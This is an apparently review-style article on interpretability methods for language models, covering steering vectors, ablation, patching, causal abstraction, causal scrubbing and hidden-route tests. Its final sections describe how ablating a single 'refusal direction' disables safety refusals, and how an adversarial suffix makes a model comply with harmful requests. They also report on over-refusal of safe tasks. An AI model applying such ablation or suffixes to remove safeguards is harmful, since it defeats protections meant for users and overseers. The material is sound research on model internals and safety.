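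Steering vectors are often built from multiple-choice questions, and they can encode the letter of an answer as well as its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. The steering vectors' average standardised advantage was 4.94 with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed. A vector that encoded only meaning would keep its advantage after the reversal, whereas one that encoded only the letter would have an equally strong effect in the wrong direction. The average of zero is consistent with a mixture of the two, so multiple-choice scores can overstate how well a vector controls the behaviour itself.

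Testing a range of steering strengths helps to separate control of a behaviour from general damage, since a model that can no longer write coherently may also stop showing the behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested eight non-zero strengths on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. The behavioural effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets, but the limits on side effects held less reliably. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on three general benchmarks, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

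The sweep should also include changes as small as those that occur naturally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models example translations or verb conversions with the answers shuffled. They then added a vector built from prompts with the correct examples. This restored much of the correct behaviour, but the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled prompts at that layer in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At its natural size it did very little. The vector controlled the answer, but this doesn't show that the model's own, much smaller change at that layer also does.

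Shih and colleagues also report an edit that supports a stronger claim. They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal representation of one written state, leaving the text unchanged. The model's next state followed from the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A vector that only favoured one answer would not produce this pattern, so the model must have been computing with the edited value.

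### When steering vectors work

Steering is unreliable for many behaviours, and an average can hide prompts on which it has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared reliable and unreliable cases across 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between paired activations used to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive examples from negative ones. Braun suggests that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

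*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that the logit lens can predict which concepts steering will affect most when the tasks are similar. The lens applies a model's final step to an intermediate activation and reads off the most likely token. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the lens's accuracy at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, in five models. For continents, the lens was right 70% of the time and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the lens was right less than 5% of the time and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01. Across five task families with different formats, the correlation was only 0.18.

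The same work casts doubt on the common practice of steering at the middle layer. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could often recover the answer, but the logit lens could not, and steering had little or no effect. Steering worked in later layers, where the logit lens could recover the answer.

These measures predict whether a vector will be effective, not whether the model normally relies on it. Billa's measure favours directions that already point towards particular output tokens. Pushing along such a direction can raise a word's score without affecting the computation that usually selects the word.

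### Different vectors with similar effects

A short calculation shows why steering cannot single out one vector. For a small push, the change in the token scores is approximately αJv, where α is the strength and J is the matrix from Shafran and Geva's formula, which converts a push into changes in the scores. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 make up the null space of J, and if there is one such vector there are infinitely many. A model with more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its activations need not have an exact null space, but many directions may come close.

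Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured shifts using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. The small average shifts reported earlier came from ten random perpendicular vectors per trait, and d was below 0.2 on average for every trait in both models. With 50 vectors, it was below 0.2 in seven of the ten trait-model combinations and between 0.24 and 0.29 in the other three.

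In another test on new topics and genres, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores. But d already divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores alone would not make it larger.

The added vectors were not really in the null space, because they changed the token scores. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the scores by 41 to 118 units, compared with 44 to 113 for the steering vector itself. The trait classifiers mostly did not detect these substantial changes in the output.

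Venkatesh and Kurapath note that adding the perpendicular vectors changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. In Qwen, geometry explains most of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moves the steered activation by that length, while replacing the steering vector with a random one moves it by about √2 times that length. If the model responds equally to all these directions, the first change in score should be about 0.71 times the second. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

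In the most surprising comparison, two sentiment vectors in Llama pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but gave similar sentiment scores (d = 0.19). One was the difference of means, and the other was the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. One possible explanation is that both steer sentiment through different components. Another is that neither has much effect on sentiment. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores at several strengths, but they give no figures for the difference between steered and unsteered text, which would decide between these explanations.

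The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the cosine could equally have been +0.54. A simple check is to steer with each vector and then with its negative. If a vector has a real effect, the two scores should move apart. Luo and colleagues did this for their sycophancy direction and found an effect of 4.23 in one direction and −3.90 in the other.

The null-space argument itself is sound, and it shows why steering needs help from a test that reads the variable. Although v and v + v₀ steer identically, their projections differ:

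(v + v₀)·h = v·h + v₀·h.

If activations vary along v₀ from one prompt to the next, the same prompts are sorted differently under the two projections. One projection can then predict the outcome probability better than the other in a matching test, even though no steering experiment could distinguish them.

### Ablation and self-repair

If ablating something damages a behaviour, the behaviour depends on it, at least for the prompts tested. This does not show that its value decides when the behaviour occurs. For example, a direction that is equally active on every prompt could be necessary for refusal without explaining why a model refuses some requests and not others.

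The experimenter should remove random directions or components of similar size for comparison, and measure other abilities to see whether the damage is general. The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting a component to zero can produce an activation that never occurs normally, while using its average removes all variation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post on testing explanations of neural networks, recommends using the component's value on a randomly chosen input. This keeps the value within its usual range but breaks its connection to the current prompt, so it tests whether the component carries relevant information.

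An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may take over. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) help to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the right name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads, which do little while the first three are present, make up for the loss. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

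McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model. They removed one layer's contribution at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a named player plays. The effect was strongest when they removed a middle layer, and later layers then restored about 70% of the lost score. Some attention layers contributed more, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text, though the repair was again incomplete.

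A backup that is inactive in the intact model can look the same as a component with no role. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This picked out the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the ranking depended on removing the right heads.

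Another remedy is to hold the backup components at their original outputs while removing the main one. When Gong and colleagues did this for the heads their method had found, the margin for the right name dropped sharply. Without this check, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the main heads hardly matter.

Self-repair can also explain why a variable passes a matching test but fails a setting test. Matching doesn't intervene on the model, so backups stay inactive. Overwriting the variable can activate them, and prompts will then keep their different outcome probabilities even if the variable carries what normally decides the outcome.

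### Patching

A successful patch shows that the copied activation carries some difference between two prompts that is enough to change the behaviour in the receiving prompt. It does not identify which part of the activation matters, because a whole activation contains thousands of numbers. It also does not show that the information at that location is necessary, since other locations may hold a copy.

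Patching in activations from unrelated text is an important control. Suppose a model stops refusing a harmful request when an experimenter copies in an activation from a harmless one. If it also stops refusing when the activation comes from a line in a weather report, the patch may simply have disrupted refusal. An activation from another harmful request should leave the refusal in place, and copying an activation from the harmful request into the harmless one should make the model refuse. The experimenter should then repeat the test on new pairs of requests, keeping the layer and position the same.

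If patching an activation at one layer has little effect, that is weak evidence that the activation is irrelevant. In the experiment with shuffled examples, Shih and colleagues replaced the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt. Doing this at a single layer produced less than 2% of the gain from doing it at that layer and every later one. Information from the shuffled examples was still available at earlier token positions, so later layers could bring it back through attention.

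### Interchange interventions

More formal tests require the researcher to say in advance what each patch should do. In causal abstraction, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm for the task and matches its variables to parts of the network. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, changing the same variable in both, and checks whether the outputs agree. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes this framework as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

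One standard task takes four items and asks whether the first pair is equal, the second pair is equal, and the two answers agree. A simple algorithm stores the answer for the first pair in a variable L. The test of L works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as (a, a, b, c). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answers disagree and the output is false.
2. Choose a source input whose first pair differs, such as (d, e, f, f). Here L is false.
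3. Put the source's value of L into the algorithm's run on the base input. Neither pair now counts as equal, so the answers agree and the output becomes true.
4. Copy the part of the network's activation that supposedly stores L from the source run to the base run.
5. Check whether the network's output also becomes true, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Measuring it is a much stricter test than checking whether a patch has any effect, because the algorithm predicts the result for each pair, including pairs where nothing should change.

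According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an early weakness was that researchers had to guess where each variable was stored. Distributed alignment search learns the location instead. It multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix R, which gives it new coordinates, and reserves some of these for the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the intervention as

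ĥ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh_base + DRh_source],

where I is the identity matrix and D keeps only the reserved coordinates. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R to minimise

−(1/N) Σ log P(c | x, ĥ),

where c is the output that the algorithm predicts for base input x after the swap, and N is the number of examples. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs.

The edited activation combines the variable from one prompt with everything else from another, as in the exchange test. But the prediction in the exchange test is that the outcome will follow the variable alone, while an algorithm's output can depend on several variables. In the equality task, L controls the output but does not govern it, because the output also depends on the second pair. Interchange tests also usually count only the most likely answer, so they can miss a change in an outcome's probability from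 55% to 95%.

### Maps that can fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map from activations to variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important are that the activations at each layer identify the input exactly and that some activation at each layer can produce any given output. A flexible enough map can then implement the algorithm itself, in place of the network, by using the activation to work out what the algorithm would do and supplying an activation that makes the network do the same.

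Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained language models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that could not do the task. The theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, but they measured accuracy on held-out data, so holding out ordinary examples does not remove the problem.

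The test is much more informative when the maps must be linear. Sutter and colleagues used orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect the activations but can't compute anything further from them. In a model with 410 million parameters, the linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task and was nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training.

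A search restricted to linear maps can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled rule for how complex a map to allow. A useful control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the accuracy is just as high there, the result is not evidence of what the network learned.

The histogram test needs a similar restriction because any function flexible enough to reproduce the outcome probability passes trivially. Passing is informative when the variable is simple, such as a projection onto one direction, and the researcher chose it before seeing the test data.

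### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the closest existing relative of the histogram test. Both keep a proposed variable fixed, let everything that supposedly doesn't matter vary, and check whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small network that takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the results, and component C is irrelevant. To test it, a program does the following:

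1. Take an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and work backwards from the output.
2. For each component that matters, pick a random input on which it should have the same meaning. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Compute A's activation from that new input, and apply the same rule to whatever feeds into A. The second and third numbers should not affect A, so they can come from yet another input.
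4. For components that supposedly don't matter, such as C, use the activation from any random input.
5. Make all the replacements in the same run, repeat for many inputs, and compare the network's average loss with its original loss.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. An explanation scores 100% if the loss is unchanged and 0% if the loss is as bad as with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of the team's explanation scored 88% and 84%, but the full version, which specified more of the mechanism, scored only 72%. In a two-layer language model, a simple explanation of how certain attention heads continue repeated text scored 35%. The team raised this to 86% by including more routes for information in the explanation.

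It is hard to say whether such scores are good. A member of the team later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, came to think its main contribution was its negative results about interpretability. Those results helped persuade the group to stop working on the subject.

Causal scrubbing reports an average, whereas the histogram test reports a spread, so the choice of measure matters. In the earlier invented example, prompts with r = 0 had a refusal probability of either 4.7% or 95.3%, depending on whether they used a fictional framing. Suppose the hypothesis includes r but leaves out the framing. Scrubbing gives each prompt the framing of a random prompt with the same r, and the average refusal rate stays at 50%, so the hypothesis looks perfect by that measure. But if we measure how well the scrubbed probabilities predict the original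 model's responses, the log loss rises from 0.19 to 1.55, which is as bad as with shuffled labels, so the hypothesis scores 0%.

The histogram test also doesn't intervene on the model, while causal scrubbing combines activations that no single text would produce. Testing the full explanation of the bracket model this way drew on up to 51 inputs in one run. Scrubbing requires inputs to match exactly on the proposed variable, which is impractical for a continuous quantity such as a projection. Redwood Research experimented with a version that allows approximate matches, much as a histogram test uses a narrow band.

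Like the histogram test, causal scrubbing cannot separate variables that always vary together. It can also pass an incomplete explanation. Suppose one part of a model applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses the rule in cases where it might be wrong. On examples where the rule always works, the second part only hurts performance. Scrubbing that part then improves performance, so an explanation that leaves it out gets a good score even though the part affects the model's behaviour.

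## Can an intervention succeed by a route the model does not normally use?

A patch or a steering vector can produce the behaviour a researcher predicted without using the model's natural mechanism, the computation it performs on unaltered inputs. The edit may cause the model to reach the same answer by a route it never uses on ordinary text.

### A three-unit example

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

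y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input, but nothing depends on it. The output depends on the second unit, but that unit is always zero. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. Suppose we run the model on the input 1 and patch along v with the value from a run on the input 5. The projection on v is 1/√2 for the input 1 and 5/√2 for the input 5, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. A patch on the third unit would have given the same output.

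Patching either unit alone does not change the output, because the output does not depend on the first unit and the second is zero in both runs. Patching along v, which combines the two, does change the output because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second can affect the output.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

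They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in this MLP's 3,072 hidden units that would swap the position. The MLP compresses these units into 768 numbers before passing them on, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions affect nothing later. They ran the same search for comparison on the model's main activation h after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

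| What the patch replaced | MLP hidden layer | Activation h after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |

All three patches work in h. In the MLP, patching the direction loses most of its effect when the unread part is removed, and replacing the whole hidden layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The whole-layer patch is the most informative because it gives every hidden unit its value from the other prompt, which should have swapped the position if the MLP normally carried it.

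Two parts of the MLP could both carry the position and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the search found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that share information. They advise searching in h itself, since everything the layers write at a token position passes through it.

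### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Natural activations usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction can have a component that those layers don't use.

They show this with the third unit of the small network, (0, 0, 1). The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and the unit's component along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that component alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit fails the test even though everyone agrees that it is the one carrying the signal.

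The calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its shorter length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would strengthen their objection, but in this example rescaling brings the output to 5, so the third unit passes the test. The test still fails to separate the two directions, because v also reaches 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit only 20%, so the test ranks them in the wrong order.

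Removing the unread part is therefore weak evidence by itself. A better check is to copy all the units that the direction mixes, as the whole-layer patch did in GPT-2. In the small network, copying the first two units gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. This check assumes that the units are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues concede that the small network's units are arbitrary, since a rotated set of axes would make v the direction that carries the signal. They argue that in a transformer, attention heads and MLPs provide natural boundaries because they do different jobs.

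Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but they regard this as a fact about the geometry of activations. They also consider the experimental evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job, so one that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if the answer stays the same. They also tested the direction on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

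Their second case study, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, is weaker. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction to make the model give the wrong answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction that only supplies the other prompt's answer would pass this test. The two studies show that the effect can occur but provide little evidence about how often it does.

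### Activations that no text produces

The patch along v works by giving the second unit a value it never has naturally. Grant and colleagues show that unnatural activations are hard to avoid. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes guarantees that every such combination stays inside.

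Grant and colleagues also tested three methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and shifting one point almost never lands it on another. The proof applies equally to tiny and huge shifts, so it does not show that steering changes how the model computes its answer.

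For Grant and colleagues, the important question is what later layers do with the change. A change is harmless to the next layer's output if it lies in the null space of that layer's weights, because the output then stays the same. A change is harmful, or "pernicious" in their term, if it switches on computation that natural inputs never use. They give the example of a small network that contains the unit

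max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Class A has the natural activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is inactive for all four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This activates the unit, which alone makes the network answer A. Adding the difference to the second class-B activation also makes the network answer A, but through a unit that class A normally uses. A success rate of 100% would not distinguish between these two routes.

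Whether the hidden route matters depends on the claim being made. An engineer who only wants the answer A may not care which unit produced it, at least on the inputs tested. But in an extended version of the example, the same edit makes the network give a third answer in contexts where it otherwise would not, so an edit that looks safe on one set of prompts can have unwanted effects on another.

Shih and colleagues found two edits that had similar effects but changed the activations in different directions. In their state-tracking task, an ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for a direct edit of the stored state. The two changes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional part of the activation that stores the state. This is only suggestive evidence of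 a different route, because later layers might convert one change into the other.

### Staying close to natural activations

One remedy is to make edits that resemble natural variation. Natural activations can lie along a curve, and pushing them in a straight line moves them off it. In one example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions follow a bell curve. Steering them in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made them too spread out by the time the mean reached 500. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead fits a curved surface to natural activations and moves along it.

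For patching, the corresponding advice is to use similar prompts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect of a component includes an interaction with whatever the rest of the network is carrying. The size of this interaction is at most

‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C,

where δ_M is the change in the component between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the information that bypasses it, and C measures how sharply the later computation curves. They ranked attention heads in two ways, by patching from the first prompt into the second and from the second into the first. When the prompts differed by a single word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. With less similar prompts on the name task, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.15.

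Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls altered activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of an intervention using a hidden route but does not remove that risk.

### Planting hidden routes

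In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by building the routes themselves. They used four open models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two main tasks: choosing a singular or plural verb, and choosing "he" or "she". Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

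where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every benchmark prompt and leaves the model's answers alone, but an edit that pushes x a little too far along u switches it on.

Liu and Chen planted 24 of these units at a time. Some wrote directly to the output, and others acted through either one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version, the units acted through 128 existing neurons and kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, some of which had no planted units. They counted a successful intervention as having the wrong mechanism if switching off the planted units flipped the answer back.

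The first attempt to identify successes through the planted route measured how far the altered activation was from natural ones. On the pronoun task, the two distance measures from earlier work (distance to the nearest natural activation, and to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones) had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. Altered activations that succeeded through the planted route tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the natural mechanism. A likely reason is that a small change could flip the decision through a planted unit, while the natural mechanism often required a larger one.

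Their own test looks at what happens after the edit:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the edited run, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the edit, but clamp every later neuron to its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears, as a fraction of its typical preference on natural prompts.

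If the preference remains after clamping, the decision did not depend on any single neuron leaving its natural range. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and tasks for distinguishing interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism from those that succeeded genuinely.

| Method | Route visible in single units | Every unit in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
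| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting onto nearby natural activations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because of how Liu and Chen labeled the cases. A newly added unit has a natural range of exactly zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation they used for labeling. The last column is a harder test, and there clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Its score of 0.94 came from verb agreement in GPT-2. Projection helped on some tasks, but no method worked reliably on pronouns in Qwen.

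Methods that search for a direction are especially likely to exploit a hidden route, because they keep whatever changes the answer. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task with visible routes present, those routes supplied most of the preference in 81 to 100% of its successes. They also ran a search that excluded the 32 directions along which the activations varied most and the direction found in the unmodified model. This restricted search still succeeded 8 to 26% of the time, mostly through the planted routes.

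In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of the ordinary search's successes that came through planted routes from nearly all to under 5%, with only a modest loss of success. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, which excluded the natural signal. Nearly all of that search's remaining successes on visible routes still depended on the planted units.

### Do unmodified models have such routes?

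Liu and Chen then applied clamping to the original models, which had nothing planted in them. They flagged a successful intervention if clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. For full patches, differences of means and ordinary distributed alignment search, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task.

The restricted search gave more varied results. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times when they excluded only the largest direction of variation, and they flagged none of these successes, so the natural signal probably extends beyond that direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, they flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement when they excluded one direction and 47 of 155 when they excluded four, about 30% in both cases. When they excluded 32, they flagged only 2 of 55.

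All the Qwen cases with one or four directions excluded came from edits at the final token. They involved neurons that are normally active but were outside their usual range, not neurons that are normally silent. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. Later layers can also compensate for clamping, as they do for ablation, which makes the result harder to interpret.

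The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against routes that the test can detect. At the same threshold, it caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted route was visible in single units, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed in range. A model could therefore rely heavily on unnatural combinations of ordinary values and still have almost no flagged cases. The test clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss routes through attention or other positions. It also needs a clear choice between two answers to define the natural ranges, which is easier to set up for "he" and "she" than for deception.

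### Which histogram tests are vulnerable?

The matching test avoids the problem because it compares natural states and never alters the model, so it cannot open a dormant route.

The matching test still needs a steering test to rule out a copy that the network does not use, and passing both does not rule out a direction like v. In the three-unit network, v·h = x/√2 on every natural input, so v·h predicts the output perfectly and passes the matching test. Steering by αv raises the output by √2α, exactly the amount predicted by the natural relationship between v·h and the output. The direction also passes the setting and exchange tests. It fails the clamping test, because holding the second unit at its natural value of zero cancels the effect of every edit along v.

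The setting test has the same problem, but only for prefixes that it changes. Setting the variable to q* leaves a prefix unchanged if its value is already q*, so any disagreement among such prefixes in the matching test will remain in the setting test. The other prefixes may reach the expected probability through a route the model does not normally use. If no prefix naturally has the value q*, there is no unchanged group for comparison, and agreement among the edited prefixes is only weak evidence about the natural mechanism.

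Liu and Chen also found that the edits that used planted routes were often the closest to natural activations, so using natural values is not a sufficient safeguard. A researcher could repeat the setting test while clamping each later MLP neuron to the range it has in prefixes whose natural value is q*. If the outcome probabilities still agree, the agreement does not depend on any single neuron leaving its range, though it could still depend on an unnatural combination of neuron values.

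## Is refusal governed by a single direction?

The best-known claim that one internal variable controls a behaviour is about refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each token position between the instruction and the answer, then kept the direction that changed refusal most while changing other behaviour least.

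The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction greatly reduced those refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so general damage does not explain the loss of refusal.

These results show that the direction controls refusal in an unusually wide range of models. Arditi and colleagues call it necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that removing it disables refusal and adding it induces refusal. That is still a claim about control, because neither experiment compared requests with the same projection onto the direction. They describe the work as an "existence proof" and say that the direction could represent harm or danger instead. Their method can't easily distinguish these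 possibilities from refusal, because it contrasts harmful requests, which the models normally refuse, with harmless ones, which they normally answer.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also reports some evidence from unaltered activations. Adding a string of characters that makes a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests lowered the activations' alignment with the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. This suggests that the direction tracks refusal as well as controlling it, though the experiment tested only one such string in one model.

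All the answers came from greedy decoding, which hides differences in refusal probability, even large ones. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) found that among models that refused every test request under greedy decoding, the average probability of a harmful continuation ranged from 0.004 to 0.211.

### Refusals that survive removal

Removing a direction is a setting test at zero, so if the direction governed refusal, all requests should then have the same refusal probability.

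Arditi and colleagues' own results suggest that a single direction does not govern refusal in every model. After they removed the direction, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of 159 requests with its default safety instructions in the prompt, and to 79.9% without them. The default instructions made little difference in Qwen 7B (79.2% with them, 74.8% without). The instructions therefore seem to affect Llama-2 through something other than this direction. This evidence is indirect because a model can give a harmless answer without refusing.

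Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similar difference between requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing the refusal direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusal of plainly benign requests stayed at 0%. The projection onto the direction was then zero in both groups, so it can't explain the remaining difference between them. We also can't tell from the average whether every harmful request now had a 20% chance of refusal or the model still consistently refused one in five.

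Maskey and colleagues mainly study over-refusal, in which a model declines a safe task, such as labelling the sentiment of a violent sentence, because the text looks dangerous. In a second comparison, removing the direction cut over-refusal from 55% to 25% and refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. They conclude that one direction suffices for harmful requests but not for over-refusal. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, since removing the direction cut over-refusal by more than half and left nearly a third of the harmful-request refusals in place.

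They also found that the over-refusal direction varied between tasks and had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.4 with the harmful-refusal direction. But the 48 over-refusals in their main dataset came from only two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. A correction designed for each task eliminated over-refusal but also cut refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 30%, so it did not isolate over-refusal either.

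These comparisons count against a governing direction, but as in any setting test, backup components or unnatural activations could also explain the result.

### Are there several refusal directions?

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two papers from 2025 that found more structure than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can mediate refusal. A cone consists of all the combinations

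a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_kv_k

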